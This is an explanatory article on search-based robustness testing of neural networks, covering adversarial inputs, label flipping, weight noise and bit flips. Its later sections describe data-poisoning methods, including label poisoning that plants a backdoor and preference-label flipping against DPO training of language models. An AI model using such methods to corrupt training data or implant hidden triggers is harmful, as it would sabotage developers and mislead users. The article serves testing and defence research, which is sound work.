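# Search-based testing of deep neural networks: finding worst-case perturbations with evolutionary algorithms, reinforcement learning and model-based optimisation

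## Neural networks, perturbations and testing by search

Search-based testing of deep neural networks is a group of methods for finding small changes to its input that make a trained network fail. The tester decides which changes to allow and how to score the damage each one does, then runs an optimisation algorithm to search for the change with the highest score. The approach comes from software engineering, where people have generated test data this way since the 1970s. Testers use it for neural networks because accuracy, the usual measure of a network's quality, is an average over ordinary test examples, and a network with an excellent average can still fail when somebody alters a few pixels.

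### Networks and perturbations

A neural network is a function, which Carlini and Wagner (2016) write as F(x) = y in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. Here x is the input (for an image, the list of its pixel values) and y is the output. The function also depends on its parameters θ, the numbers learned in training. In a classifier with m classes, y is a list of m class probabilities that add up to 1, and the predicted label is the class with the highest probability. For example, a network that reads handwritten digits might give a picture a probability of 0.7 for "3", 0.2 for "8" and a total of 0.1 for the other eight digits, so its predicted label is "3".

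During training, the network receives examples with their correct answers, called training labels. An algorithm adjusts θ to lower the loss, a number that grows as the probability the network assigns to the correct label falls. Accuracy is the share of examples whose predicted label is correct, and testers normally measure it on data left out of training.

A perturbation is a deliberate change to an input, a training label or a parameter, made to see how the network's behaviour changes. Most of the research concerns inputs, especially images. For deep networks it started with *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, in which Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) looked for the smallest alteration that would make a network put an image in a wrong class of their choosing. They found one for every sample they tried, on every network, and the altered images were hard to tell from the originals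 by eye. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) described such alterations as "small but intentionally worst-case perturbations", which is still a fair description of what the search is meant to find.

"Small" needs a measure, and the three common ones are norms, ways of boiling a whole list of pixel changes down to one number. Take a grey picture of a digit with 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, each between 0 (black) and 1 (white), and compare two perturbations of it:

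| Norm | What it measures | One pixel changed from 0 to 1 | All 784 pixels changed by 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | The largest change to any single pixel | 1 | 0.01 |
| L2 | The square root of the sum of the squared changes | 1 | 0.28 |
| L0 | The number of pixels changed | 1 | 784 |

A limit of 0.05 on the L-infinity norm therefore allows the faint change to the whole picture and forbids the single bright dot. A limit of one pixel on the L0 norm does the reverse. Carlini and Wagner concede that no such metric matches human perception perfectly. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel can change many pixel values, though a person would hardly notice.

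For changes like that, testers usually limit the settings directly. *Search-Based Robustness Testing of Laptop Refurbishing Robotic Software* (Isaku, Sartaj and colleagues, 2026) does this for the networks that find screws for a laptop-repairing robot at the Danish Technological Institute. The perturbation is a soft-edged coloured spot on the camera image, described by seven numbers: two for the centre, one for the radius, one for how softly the spot fades, and three for the shifts in blue, green and red. The radius must be between 8 and 80 pixels, and each colour may shift by at most 48 on a scale of 0 to 255. Each list of seven values is a perturbation strategy, and all the lists within the limits make up the search space.

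### What a search needs

How a tester can search depends on their access to the network. A white-box tester can read the network's parameters and compute with them, while a black-box tester can only submit inputs and observe outputs. The US standards agency NIST (2025) uses a slightly different definition, in which a white-box attacker also knows the training data. NIST also divides black-box attacks into score-based attacks, where the network returns class probabilities or similar scores, and decision-based attacks, where it returns only the predicted label, which gives the search much less information.

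The search also needs an objective function, the number that it tries to maximise. For an image classifier, this could be how far the correct label's probability falls. Scoring one strategy on the network under test is one evaluation. The evaluation budget is the number of evaluations, or the computing time, that the search may use. Budgets vary widely because some evaluations take much longer than others. Running an image through a small classifier takes a fraction of a second, but scoring a strategy that alters training labels may require a new training run.

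Finally, the search needs an oracle, the rule that decides whether an output counts as a failure. This differs from the objective function, though the two are easy to confuse. If a perturbation cuts the probability of the correct label from 0.9 to 0.6, the objective rises, but the predicted label is still correct, so the output is not a failure. Isaku and colleagues separate the two. Their search lowers the detector's confidence and the accuracy of the boxes it draws around screws, and they then apply fixed thresholds to decide whether the detector has missed, misnamed or misplaced a screw, or given conflicting answers.

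Providing an oracle takes almost no work when the perturbation is tiny, because the correct label of the original image still holds. This gets harder as the search moves further from labelled data. In *The Maturation of Search-Based Software Testing*, Cohen (2019) still counted the oracle among the main unsolved problems of the whole field, including for ordinary software. One partial answer is a metamorphic relation, a rule about how outputs must relate when inputs change in a known way. In *DeepEvolution*, Ben Braiek and Khomh (2019) give the example of the sine function. A tester who does not know the value of sin(x) can still check that the program gives the same result for x and π − x. For images, the equivalent rule is that a slightly brighter picture of a car should still be labelled a car.

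*GAN-enhanced Simulation-driven DNN Testing in Absence of Ground Truth* (2025) describes how to test a vision network for Mars exploration when simulators cannot supply correct answers for the images they produce. The researchers tried four objective functions that do not need those answers, and the one based on geometric transformations led the search to the inputs on which the network performed worst.

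### The idea from software engineering

*Search Based Software Engineering*, a 2012 tutorial by Harman, McMinn and colleagues, reduces the method to two ingredients, a representation of the candidate solutions and a fitness function (the evolutionary term for an objective function) that separates better candidates from worse ones. If testers can express the test goal as a number, a general-purpose search method can increase that number without analysing the program.

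A small example from McMinn (2004), in *Search-based Software Test Data Generation*, makes this concrete. A program takes three whole numbers as the sides of a triangle and reports what kind of triangle they form. To exercise the part of the code that handles equilateral triangles, a tester needs three equal numbers. If each number lies between 1 and 100, random inputs will hit that case once in 10,000 tries. But the tester can replace the yes-or-no condition with a distance: the gap between the first two sides plus the gap between the last two. For sides 40, 50 and 60 the distance is 20. Raising the first side to 41 brings it down to 19. A method that knows nothing about triangles can keep every one-unit change that lowers the distance, and it will arrive at 50, 50, 50. (Lowering a distance is the same as raising its negative, so this is still maximisation.)

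Hill climbing, which improves a candidate step by step, depends on a score that changes gradually. McMinn describes two ways it can get stuck. It can reach a local optimum, where every nearby candidate is worse but a better one exists further away, or a plateau, where every nearby candidate scores the same. A classifier that returns only its predicted label produces large plateaus because most small perturbations don't change the label. Class probabilities usually change a little with each perturbation, so they can guide the search.

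Search-based testing goes back to Miller and Spooner's *Automatic Generation of Floating-Point Test Data* (1976), which proposed numerical maximisation as a less demanding alternative to symbolic execution, in which a tool works through a program with algebraic symbols instead of running it on actual values. According to McMinn, nobody extended their work until 1990, when Bogdan Korel applied it to Pascal programs. Harman and Jones named the wider field in *Search-based software engineering* (2001), which argued that all of software engineering suited metaheuristics, general-purpose search methods such as genetic algorithms that assume little about the problem. By Cohen's count, testing accounted for 927 of the field's 1,729 publications up to 2017.

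*Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2014) used evolutionary search to produce images that are meaningless to people but that a deep network classified as familiar objects with at least 99.6% confidence. The paper studied how networks recognise images, and it built up its images instead of slightly altering existing ones. In 2019, Ben Braiek and Khomh explicitly applied search-based software testing to neural networks. They used seven metaheuristics to search over settings for brightness, blur, rotation and similar transformations. One of their tests compared a digit classifier with a copy that stored its parameters at lower precision. Starting from 50 images, each metaheuristic found between 24 and 71 altered images that the two versions classified differently, while TensorFuzz, an existing tool that adds random noise to promising inputs, found 8.

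### Why gradients do not settle the matter

When a tester has white-box access to a network, meaning its parameters are open, gradients are the sensible first choice for finding harmful pixel changes. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input has one entry per pixel, which gives how fast the loss rises as that pixel gets brighter. The tester can compute all the entries together, with about as much computation as running the network a few times, and then shift every pixel in the direction that raises the loss. Goodfellow and colleagues' attack does this in a single step. Carlini and Wagner, also working with white-box access, found adversarial examples for every image they tried.

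Testers often cannot see a network's parameters and may only be able to query it through a paid service. With this black-box access, they can still estimate the gradient by nudging each pixel up and down and recording how the scores change. The plain version of this takes 1,568 evaluations for one gradient on a 784-pixel image, and colour photographs have far more pixels. NIST lists several other methods, including attacking a substitute network with open parameters and hoping that the result carries over.

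Discrete choices are a more basic obstacle. A gradient describes the effect of a very small step, but replacing one word with another, flipping a training label from "cat" to "dog", or switching a kind of perturbation on or off can't be done in very small steps. NIST notes a related difficulty with network traffic and malware, where attacks designed for continuous data produce examples that break the rules of the format and could never occur.

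The tested system may also contain much more than the network. Sohail, Illaramendi and Arrieta (2026), in *Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search*, tested a small wheeled robot in a simulator and then in reality. The network turns each camera image into a steering command, and the robot's movement determines the next image. The tester wants to know whether the robot leaves its lane, and many simulators supply no gradient for that. The network's own gradient can also be misleading because, as Sohail and colleagues point out, a large change in one steering command need not cause a failure, while a run of small deviations can add up to one. They still use gradients to find the parts of the image that most influence the steering, and an evolutionary search then concentrates its changes there.

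### Random search, and searches that find nothing

The simplest search draws strategies at random, scores each one and keeps the best. It doesn't use earlier results to choose new strategies, which makes it the natural baseline. A more complex method is worth using only if it beats random search on the same budget.

If a random search evaluates k different strategies out of N, its chance of finding the single best one is k/N. This is because the search is equivalent to putting all N strategies in a random order and evaluating the first k, and the best strategy is equally likely to be at any of the N positions. With ten factors (kinds of perturbation) at five levels each, N is 5 to the power of 10, or 9,765,625. With a budget of 1,000 evaluations, the chance of finding the best strategy is then about 0.01%.

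Random search can still work because testers rarely need the very best strategy. If any strategy in the top 1% will do, 300 random draws have about a 95% chance of including at least one, however large the space is. The success of random search therefore depends mostly on how common damaging strategies are, and the evidence on that is mixed. In *Simple Black-Box Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Networks* (2016), researchers strongly changed one randomly chosen pixel, and a few attempts were often enough to make a network misclassify a low-resolution image. However, some of the altered pixels had values outside the normal range, which makes it easier to cause a misclassification.

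Szegedy and colleagues report nearly the opposite. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 caused no errors in two of their digit classifiers, but optimised changes with an average size of about 0.06 made both misclassify every image. Isaku and colleagues' results fall in between. Random search produced failures at rates of 1.5% to 9.9%, while their evolutionary search reached 10.4% to 26.3% with smaller changes.

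A search can find a failure, but it cannot prove that none exists. That requires verification, a mathematical proof that no allowed perturbation makes the network fail. NIST names computational complexity as the main limitation of verification methods. An unsuccessful search can be misleading. A defence called defensive distillation had cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but the new attacks in Carlini and Wagner's paper succeeded against it every time.

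## Perturbation strategies over inputs, labels and parameters

Most of the perturbations described so far alter the inputs to a trained network. A network can also fail because some of its training labels were wrong or because its parameters changed, and these faults can occur together. *A Tale of Two Cities* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2022) puts input, label and parameter perturbations into one formulation, so that a single search can choose among them.

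### Three conditions for robustness

A training procedure takes inputs X, their correct outputs Y and a configuration θ, and returns a network f_θ. The configuration θ includes the architecture, the training settings and the learned parameters. A robust network must satisfy three conditions.

When an input x is perturbed to x̂, the network f_θ must still return the correct output y for x, so f_θ(x̂) = y must hold whenever ‖x − x̂‖ < σ. The bound σ limits the size of the perturbation under a chosen norm.

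When labels are perturbed, the network learns from a set Ŷ that contains wrong labels, and it must still give the correct output for every x. A matrix τ gives the probability that a label of one class turns into a label of another. The condition also has a limit δ, which the article defines inconsistently. Its text treats δ as the distance between the wrong label and the correct one, but its formula measures the distance between the network's output and the wrong label.

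For changed parameters, f_θ(x) = f_θ̂(x) = y must hold whenever ‖θ − θ̂‖ < η, where θ̂ is the altered configuration.

Read literally, these conditions are very strict. An unaltered input counts as a perturbation of size zero, so a network violates the input condition if it gets a single ordinary example wrong, as nearly every real classifier does. The useful quantity is therefore how far performance falls under a perturbation.

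### Factors, strategies and the search loop

The article lists ten factors and leaves the list open:

| What changes | Factors |
|---|---|
| Inputs | Adversarial attack; out-of-distribution data (inputs unlike the training data) |
| Labels | Label flipping; label noise |
| Configuration | Changes to weights, biases, convolutional layers or fully connected layers; number of processor threads; random seed |

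Not all of these fit the conditions neatly. The random seed is the number that starts the random choices made in training, and seed 7 is no closer to seed 8 than to seed 9,000, so a limit on distance means little. Still, Zhang and colleagues trained a network 30 times to diagnose heart-rhythm disorders, changing only the seed, and found that average differences in performance could exceed 10%. For a network that sorts photographs of waste, wrong labels in the training data reduced accuracy by 4.89%.

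For each factor, the tester fixes a list of allowed settings. A strategy takes one setting from each list, so the set of all strategies is the product T₁ × T₂ × … × T_N, where Tᵢ is the list for factor i. One strategy might be "attack of size 0.003, 20% of labels flipped, weights unchanged". The tester applies the strategy to the inputs, labels and configuration, then trains or runs the network with the results. Each setting is a procedure for computing a change, and applying it can involve its own optimisation. An attack of size 0.003, for example, computes a different pixel change for every image.

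The proposed search keeps the strategies in a pool and repeats three steps, the last of which is optional. "Select" takes candidates from the pool. "Evaluate" applies each one and measures how much it changes a score of the network's confidence. "Transform" alters some of the better strategies so that the search can leave the region it has already explored. The altered strategies are then mixed with the unaltered ones for the next round. Evolutionary algorithms, reinforcement learning, sequential model-based optimisation and a method that repeatedly divides the pool all fit this loop. The article reports no search experiment, so it offers no evidence that any of these methods beats random search.

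### How many strategies there are

If the space is small enough, a tester can try every strategy without a search. Zhang and colleagues put the number of strategies at 2^(TN) for N factors with T modifications each. That formula counts every subset of the TN modifications, including subsets that set blur to level 2 and level 4 at once. Under the article's definition, a strategy has one setting per factor, so each factor offers T levels plus "off", which gives (T + 1)^N strategies.

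| Factors (N) | Levels (T) | One level per factor, (T + 1)^N | Every subset, 2^(TN) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| 3 | 5 | 216 | 32,768 |
| 4 | 5 | 1,296 | 1,048,576 |
| 10 | 5 | 60,466,176 | about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ |

The two counts are equal when each factor is either on or off, but the gap grows quickly as levels are added. For four factors with five levels each, the gap determines whether a full test is practical. *TESTIFAI* (Arif, Botoeva and Hartung, 2026) ran all 1,296 combinations on each of five networks, four for images and one for text.

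They applied the perturbations in a fixed order. Order can matter, because blurring a noisy image smooths the noise away, while adding noise after blurring leaves the noise sharp. Counting every order separately raises their three-factor total from 216 to 916. With four factors, the total is 18,321, still far below a million.

Whether 1,296 strategies is a small number depends on how long each one takes to evaluate. Arif and colleagues changed only inputs, so they never had to retrain a network. If each strategy needed an hour of training, all 1,296 would take 54 days on one machine.

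### Interaction between factors

If the damage from different factors added up, a tester could measure each factor alone and calculate the damage from any combination. Zhang and colleagues tested whether it does on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten equally common classes. They used three perturbations: the one-step gradient attack of Goodfellow and colleagues, label flipping in 20% of the training data, and a random change to the weights. Each was either on or off, which gave eight combinations.

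Without perturbations, the network had an accuracy of 77.24%. The input attack alone lowered it by 30.72 percentage points, and the weight change alone lowered it by 34.75. Together they lowered it by 57.79 points, less than the 65.47-point sum of their separate effects. The article concludes that testers cannot infer the effect of a combination from the effects of its parts.

The numbers support a weaker conclusion. A drop of 65.47 points would have left accuracy at 11.77%, close to the 10% expected from guessing among ten equally common classes. Random damage to the weights can't push accuracy far below 10%, although a strong attack that steers every image to a wrong class can. Further damage therefore has less effect as accuracy approaches 10%, so part of the shortfall may be a floor effect. Adding the separate drops also counts an image twice if each perturbation alone would cause the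 network to misclassify it, even though the image can fail only once when both are present.

Arif and colleagues instead expect the accuracy under two perturbations that act independently to equal the product of the accuracies under each one, which here is 46.52% × 42.49%, or 19.77%. This method is also flawed, because images the network misclassified before any perturbation lower both accuracies and so count twice. Dividing the product by the original accuracy corrects for this.

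| Assumption | Predicted drop (points) | Observed drop minus prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Drops add up | 65.47 | −7.68 |
| Accuracies multiply | 57.47 | +0.32 |
| Accuracies multiply, corrected for original errors | 51.65 | +6.14 |

The same result can show that a combination of factors has a weaker effect than expected, almost exactly the expected effect, or a stronger one, depending on the baseline the tester uses for "no interaction". A claim that factors interact means little unless the tester states that baseline.

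Zhang and colleagues also report that adding label flipping to the other two perturbations slightly reduced the damage. Label flipping may really offset some of the others' effect, but the difference could also be due to chance. They describe only eight runs for the eight combinations, and their heart-rhythm experiment shows that changing the seed can change the results substantially.

Changes to inputs and weights can be expected to interact because a network multiplies values by weights. If a value x rises by ε and its weight w by δ, their product rises by wε + xδ + δε, and the last term appears only when both change. *Non-Singular Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks* (Tsai, Hsu et al., 2021) derives an upper limit on the error that joint changes can cause in a whole network, and the limit contains terms of this kind. It does not prove that joint changes do more damage than the two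 changes made separately would add up to, because changes can partly cancel. But in the paper's experiments with handwritten digits, a network trained to resist input attacks was less robust to weight changes than an ordinary network, which shows the danger of testing one factor alone.

How the tester chooses the perturbations also matters. Pang, Ji and colleagues (2019) found in *A Tale of Evil Twins* that optimising input and model changes together can do more harm than the sum of their separate effects. In the CIFAR-10 test, the weight change was random rather than optimised together with the input change.

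Other experiments find interactions in both directions. In *Modality Fault Lines*, Kang, Wu and colleagues (2026) damaged the text, images and sound in 273 questions for AI models that accept all three. In the four models they studied most closely, damaging media together lowered the average score by less than the sum of the drops from damaging each one separately, for every combination of media. The gap was 0.94 points for Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus with damaged text and images, and 22.62 points for Gemini 3 Flash with all three damaged, although 5 of the 16 gaps were not statistically significant. A floor effect is unlikely to explain this, because the models still averaged about 65% to 78% with all three media damaged, compared with 29% to 38% when they received only the question and the answer options.

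Kang and colleagues also found that testing only the highest level of every factor can miss worse combinations. In all 14 models they tested, heavy visual noise did 0.5 to 3.6 points more harm alongside mildly damaged text than alongside badly damaged text.

For robots, two perturbations together often reduce success more than they would if their effects were independent. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) tests a model that controls a simulated robot arm from camera images and written instructions. The tests pair perturbations from six factors, such as lighting and camera position, with 2,000 trials per condition. Success under both perturbations was consistently lower than independence predicts, by a measure that has the same sign as the corrected multiplication above.

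*LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) reports a more extreme case. Across five robot models, two perturbations each left success rates of at least 69.6% when applied alone, but only 9.2% to 12.9% when applied together. Multiplying the separate effects would have predicted more than 60% for every model. But the benchmark has eight test tasks, and the five models, though quite different, all succeeded about one time in eight. The combination may have made most of the tasks impossible, in which case we would learn little about the models from this result.

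Averages can also hide interactions between perturbations. Sawada and Kasahara (2026), in *Beyond Single-Axis Testing*, ran robot models from 400 starting situations, first under each of six perturbations separately and then under all six together. For one model at medium severity, 13.50% of the situations succeeded under every separate perturbation but failed under the combination. Another 13.75% failed under at least one separate perturbation but succeeded under the combination. These differences almost cancelled out in the average, although they affected more than a quarter of the situations. Sawada and Kasahara warn that when success rates are near zero, finding no interaction is weak evidence that none exists.

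Accuracy can sometimes be predicted even when factors interact. Arif and colleagues trained a statistical model on results for single factors and pairs, and it predicted average accuracy over groups of three- and four-factor combinations with an error below 7%. They caution that this fails when three or more factors interact in ways that don't appear in tests of pairs.

### An example with blur, noise and brightness

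Suppose a tester can blur an image, add noise to it and brighten it, each at a whole-number level from 0 to 5. A strategy is then a list (b, n, l) of the levels of blur, noise and brightness. To keep the images recognisable, the three levels may add up to at most 5. The drop in accuracy, in percentage points, is

J = 2b + 3n + l + bn − nl.

These numbers are invented for illustration. On its own, each level of blur subtracts 2 points, each level of noise 3 and each level of brightness 1. The term bn makes blur and noise more harmful together, while −nl makes brightness offset some of the harm from noise.

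Without the limit on the total there would be 6³ = 216 strategies. The limit leaves 56: one with no perturbation, 15 with one factor, 30 with two and 10 with all three. Some of them score as follows:

| Strategy (b, n, l) | Drop J |
|---|---|
| (5, 0, 0) | 10 |
| (0, 5, 0) | 15 |
| (0, 0, 5) | 5 |
| (0, 4, 1) | 9 |
| (1, 4, 0) | 18 |
| (2, 3, 0) | 19 |
| (3, 2, 0) | 18 |

The largest loss is 19 points, which occurs only at (2, 3, 0). A tester who varies one factor at a time misses it and finds at most 15, with noise at level 5. Adding the single-factor losses doesn't reveal it either. Blur at level 2 causes a loss of 4 points and noise at level 3 a loss of 9, so the predicted loss for the combination is 13, less than the 15 from noise alone.

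Adjusting one level at a time from (0, 5, 0) fails as well. Raising blur or brightness breaks the limit, and lowering noise to level 4 reduces the drop to 12. The tester has to change two entries at once, exchanging one level of noise for one of blur, to reach a drop of 18. A second exchange of the same kind brings it to 19.

Only three of the 56 strategies score above 15, and all three combine blur with noise and leave brightness at zero. Testing every factor alone at every level takes 15 evaluations and finds none of these three. Fifteen different strategies drawn at random from the 56 have a 62% chance of including at least one of them.

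## Searching over training labels and model parameters

Searching over training labels takes far more computation than searching over inputs. A network uses its labels only during training, so evaluating each label perturbation requires training a new network on the altered labels. Searching over learned weights takes about as much computation as searching over inputs, because the tester can overwrite some of the weights and rerun the test.

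If training takes an hour and testing takes a minute, 1,000 evaluations take about 42 days for a search over labels and 17 hours for a search over weights. Label scores are also noisier because the result of a training run depends on its random seed, as the heart-rhythm experiment by Zhang and colleagues showed. A single run per strategy may therefore not reveal which of two sets of wrong labels does more harm. Training several networks per strategy would help, but it multiplies the computing time.

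### Label flipping as a two-level problem

The label transition matrix τ from the label condition for robustness is a coarse way to describe wrong labels. Here is an invented matrix for three classes, in which each row adds up to 1:

| Correct label | Becomes "cat" | Becomes "dog" | Becomes "truck" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Dog | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Truck | 0 | 0 | 1 |

With 1,000 pictures in each class, about 300 cats would be labelled "dog" and about 100 dogs "cat", while all the trucks would keep their correct label. A ten-class matrix has only 90 entries to set, since the last entry in each row follows from the other nine. But the matrix doesn't determine which 300 cats get the wrong label, and some cats may matter much more than others.

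Choosing labels one by one gives the tester full control but makes the search space much larger. There are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to pick 10 labels out of 1,000. In a ten-class problem, each of those labels can be changed to any of nine wrong ones, which raises the number to about 9 × 10³².

Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2018), in *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks*, wrote this choice as an optimisation problem for classifiers with two classes. Let u be a list with one entry per training example, 1 for a label to flip and 0 for a label to keep. The tester looks for

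u* = argmax L(w(u)), subject to u₁ + u₂ + … + u_m = p.

Here m is the number of training examples, p is the number of flips, w(u) denotes the parameters learned from the flipped labels, and L is the average loss on separate validation examples with correct labels. This is a bilevel (two-level) problem because scoring any candidate u involves a second optimisation, the training run that produces w(u). The loss has to come from separate examples because a flexible network can memorise wrong labels, and its training loss would then be low even if it did badly on new examples.

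*Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) explains that neural networks make the inner problem harder. Early attacks on training data solved it exactly, which is feasible for simpler classifiers such as support vector machines, which separate two classes with the widest gap they can. For networks, one later method replaced full training with several gradient steps and calculated how changes to the training data would affect their result. This took so much memory that the method built its harmful examples one at a time, and its inventors applied it only to a single-layer network.

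### The greedy method

Paudice and colleagues avoided the full search by choosing one flip at a time. Their algorithm starts from the correct labels and runs for p rounds. In each round, it tests every label separately by flipping it, training a classifier, recording the validation loss and restoring the label. It then permanently flips the label that gave the highest loss.

Picking 10 labels out of 1,000 this way takes 1,000 + 999 + … + 991 = 9,955 training runs. That is far fewer than 2.6 × 10²³, but still too many for most deep networks. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with nine possible wrong labels each, so finding the first flip alone would take 450,000 training runs, or about 51 years at an hour each.

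Paudice and colleagues limited the computation by using linear classifiers with only 100 training examples. They tested three tasks: diagnosing breast cancer, telling handwritten 1s from 7s, and filtering spam. Flipping 20 of the 100 labels multiplied the average error by 2.8, 6.0 and 4.5 respectively, so a fairly small number of wrong labels can seriously damage a simple classifier. The experiment had no comparison with random flips, so it's unclear how much of the damage came from the choice of labels. It's also unclear how close the greedy choice came to the true worst case. A greedy search can miss flips that do little harm separately but a lot together, just as adjusting one level at a time missed the worst mix of blur and noise.

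The most damaging flips may also be easy to spot. Paudice and colleagues expected many of them to be far from the boundary between the classes, where a wrong label differs from the labels around it. They therefore relabelled each training example to match the majority of its nearest neighbours. With 20% of the labels flipped, relabelling brought the error back to about its original level on two of the tasks, and close to it on the digits.

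*Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks* (Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach, 2025) instead focuses on the support vectors that most influence the boundary, partly because flips far from it are easy to detect. The "worst" labels therefore depend on whether the tester limits only the number of flips or also requires them to be hard to detect.

### Random and chosen flips

In one special case, a greedy choice of label flips is provably optimal, and the same case explains why random flips tend to be much weaker. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) studies networks with extremely wide layers. When there are two classes and the training setting strongly limits the influence of single examples, such a network classifies a test image by a weighted vote. Training example i contributes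 yᵢQᵢ, where yᵢ is its label (+1 or −1) and Qᵢ measures how closely the network relates that example to the test image. The sign of the total gives the predicted class.

Flipping a label changes the total by twice that example's contribution, whatever the other labels are. The way to change the prediction with the fewest flips is therefore to start with the examples that contribute most in its favour.

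Suppose 1,000 training examples have votes of equal weight, 550 for the correct class and 450 against it, so the correct class leads by 100. If a tester flips the labels of 51 examples that vote for the correct class, the lead becomes −2 and the prediction changes. Random flips reduce the lead more slowly because some of them turn votes for the wrong class into votes for the correct one. Flipping a random fraction q of the labels leaves, on average, a fraction 1 − 2q of the lead. After 51 random flips, the correct class still leads by about 90 on average, and the average lead reaches zero only when half of the labels, 500 of them, have been flipped.

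In real training, the weights are unequal and the contributions can interact, but the difference is in the same direction. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels*, compared chosen and random flips on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, using one-layer classifiers and a small two-layer network. With the same number of flips, the chosen ones generally lowered accuracy more, averaged over six runs. Altering 5% of the labels in each pass through the training data could reduce accuracy or make training unstable. However, the attacker chose new flips in each of 200 passes, which can affect far more than 5% of the examples in total, so the results don't carry over directly to a data set with a fixed 5% of wrong labels.

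The voting case also allows proofs. Mohgaonkar and colleagues calculate, for each test image, exactly how many label changes the prediction can withstand. On CIFAR-10, some correct predictions were provably safe against any 1,000 changes, or 2% of the training labels, whereas an earlier method could guarantee none beyond 500. Each guarantee covers a single image, but an attacker has to use one set of wrong labels against all the images at once, so overall accuracy in the worst case could be higher than the guarantees suggest.

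The proofs apply to a rather special network. They are exact only for infinitely wide layers, although the error shrinks as real layers get wider. For CIFAR-10, the network received image features that another model had learned without labels, and its one hidden layer lacked the usual non-linear step. A deep network that learns everything from labelled images could be much easier or harder to damage.

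### Scoring labels without retraining

Most recent work on larger models avoids the training run by maximising a quantity that is quicker to compute. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi do this within a single training run. Each training step averages the gradients from a batch of examples, and each label affects one term in that average. The attacker calculates how far each possible label flip would turn the average away from its direction under the correct labels, then makes the flips with the largest effect. For a one-layer classifier, this is provably the best choice at that step. It may not produce the worst final network, because a flip that does less harm now could do more harm later.

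El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi also found that, for the same number of flipped labels, attackers who could choose from more labels often did more damage. An attacker who can alter half of the labels and flips a tenth of those changes 5% of the total, as does one who can alter a tenth and flips half of those. Wider choice would help if a few labels matter far more than the rest, since a larger pool is likely to contain more of them.

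Gradients can also guide the choice of labels directly if the labels are temporarily allowed to be fractions. *Label Poisoning is All You Need* (2023) uses this approach to create a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes a network misclassify images containing a particular mark, rather than to reduce accuracy in general. It adjusts soft labels, such as 80% cat and 20% dog, until training on them closely follows the training of a network that already has the backdoor. It then rounds to ordinary labels, flipping those where the soft label points most confidently to a wrong class.

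For language models, the labels often record which of two answers a person preferred. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on such comparisons. The loss for one comparison is −log s(z), where s is the logistic function and z measures how much more strongly the model favours the preferred answer than a reference model does. Its gradient is −(1 − s(z))∇z with the original label and s(z)∇z with the label flipped, so flipping the label adds ∇z to the gradient. If z is a linear function of the parameters, ∇z is constant, and a given flip shifts the gradient by the same amount throughout training.

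*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) uses this property to search without a training run. The attacker picks the model that training should produce, then looks for a set of flips whose fixed shifts add up to the required change in the gradient. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) uses a greedy version of this search to create test data for defences. At each step it picks the flip that best matches the remaining change. If the allowed flips cannot reach the target, it tries easier targets.

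The calculation assumes that the loss has a single lowest point, so that a zero gradient identifies where training ends. The loss of a full language model may not have a single lowest point, and the model's z is not linear in the parameters. Good results under these assumptions are therefore weak evidence about the worst labels for a real chatbot.

There is some evidence that flipping chosen training labels harms deep language models too. Bal and colleagues flipped the most influential labels in a set of film reviews, then fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, to tell positive reviews from negative ones. Its accuracy fell substantially, and fell further with more flips. But when a deep network has many classes, even which new label is best can be unclear. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2022) suggests choosing the class with the largest training loss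 as a rule of thumb.

Few studies have used evolutionary algorithms, reinforcement learning or model-based search on training labels. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, sort attack algorithms into six groups, including label flipping, two-level optimisation and generative models, but none is specific to these searches. Some work on graphs, such as social networks, does use reinforcement learning. *Non-target-specific Node Injection Attacks on Graph Neural Networks* describes an agent that adds fake profiles to a graph and chooses their links and labels one after another. The agent in *Reinforcement Learning For Data Poisoning on Graph Neural Networks* (2021) changes the structure or features of training graphs but not their labels.

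Training time probably explains much of this gap. An evolutionary search with 50 strategies and 100 generations needs 5,000 evaluations, which would take 208 days if each one required an hour of training. People who test their own training data can also see the whole network, so they have less need for a search that works without gradients.

### Weight noise, mutation testing and stored bits

A tester searching over weights can feasibly run thousands of evaluations. The simplest perturbation is random noise, which changes many weights slightly at once. Adding it tests how well a network tolerates imprecision, such as rounding or imperfect hardware. Zhang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test showed that damage to the weights can be serious even when it is not carefully chosen.

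Testers instead use mutation testing to judge a set of tests. In ordinary software, the tester makes many copies of a program, each with one small fault, and counts how many of the faulty copies the tests detect. For a neural network, the fault might be a changed weight, a disabled neuron or some wrong training labels. A fault that changes only a few predictions is more useful for judging whether the tests are thorough than the most damaging fault, which any test would detect. Faults in the training data again require new training runs, and the tester has to train several copies with the fault and several without it to separate its effect from that of the random seed.

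A third perturbation flips individual bits, the zeros and ones a computer uses to store each weight. Hardware faults can do this. The size of the change depends heavily on which bit flips. In *SBFA*, Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2025) give the example of a weight of 0.5 in a common 16-bit format. Flipping one bit turns it into 32,768, flipping another turns it into −0.5, and flipping a third changes it only to about 0.5005.

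This makes random bit changes a strong baseline. If one bit in 16 can produce an enormous value, ten random changes have a 48% chance of hitting at least one such bit. *BitHydra* (2025) reports that a few arbitrary bit flips often crash a language model, and that models which keep running often produce garbled text. A tester who just wants to break the model may need little searching, but finding a fault that leaves the weights looking normal is harder.

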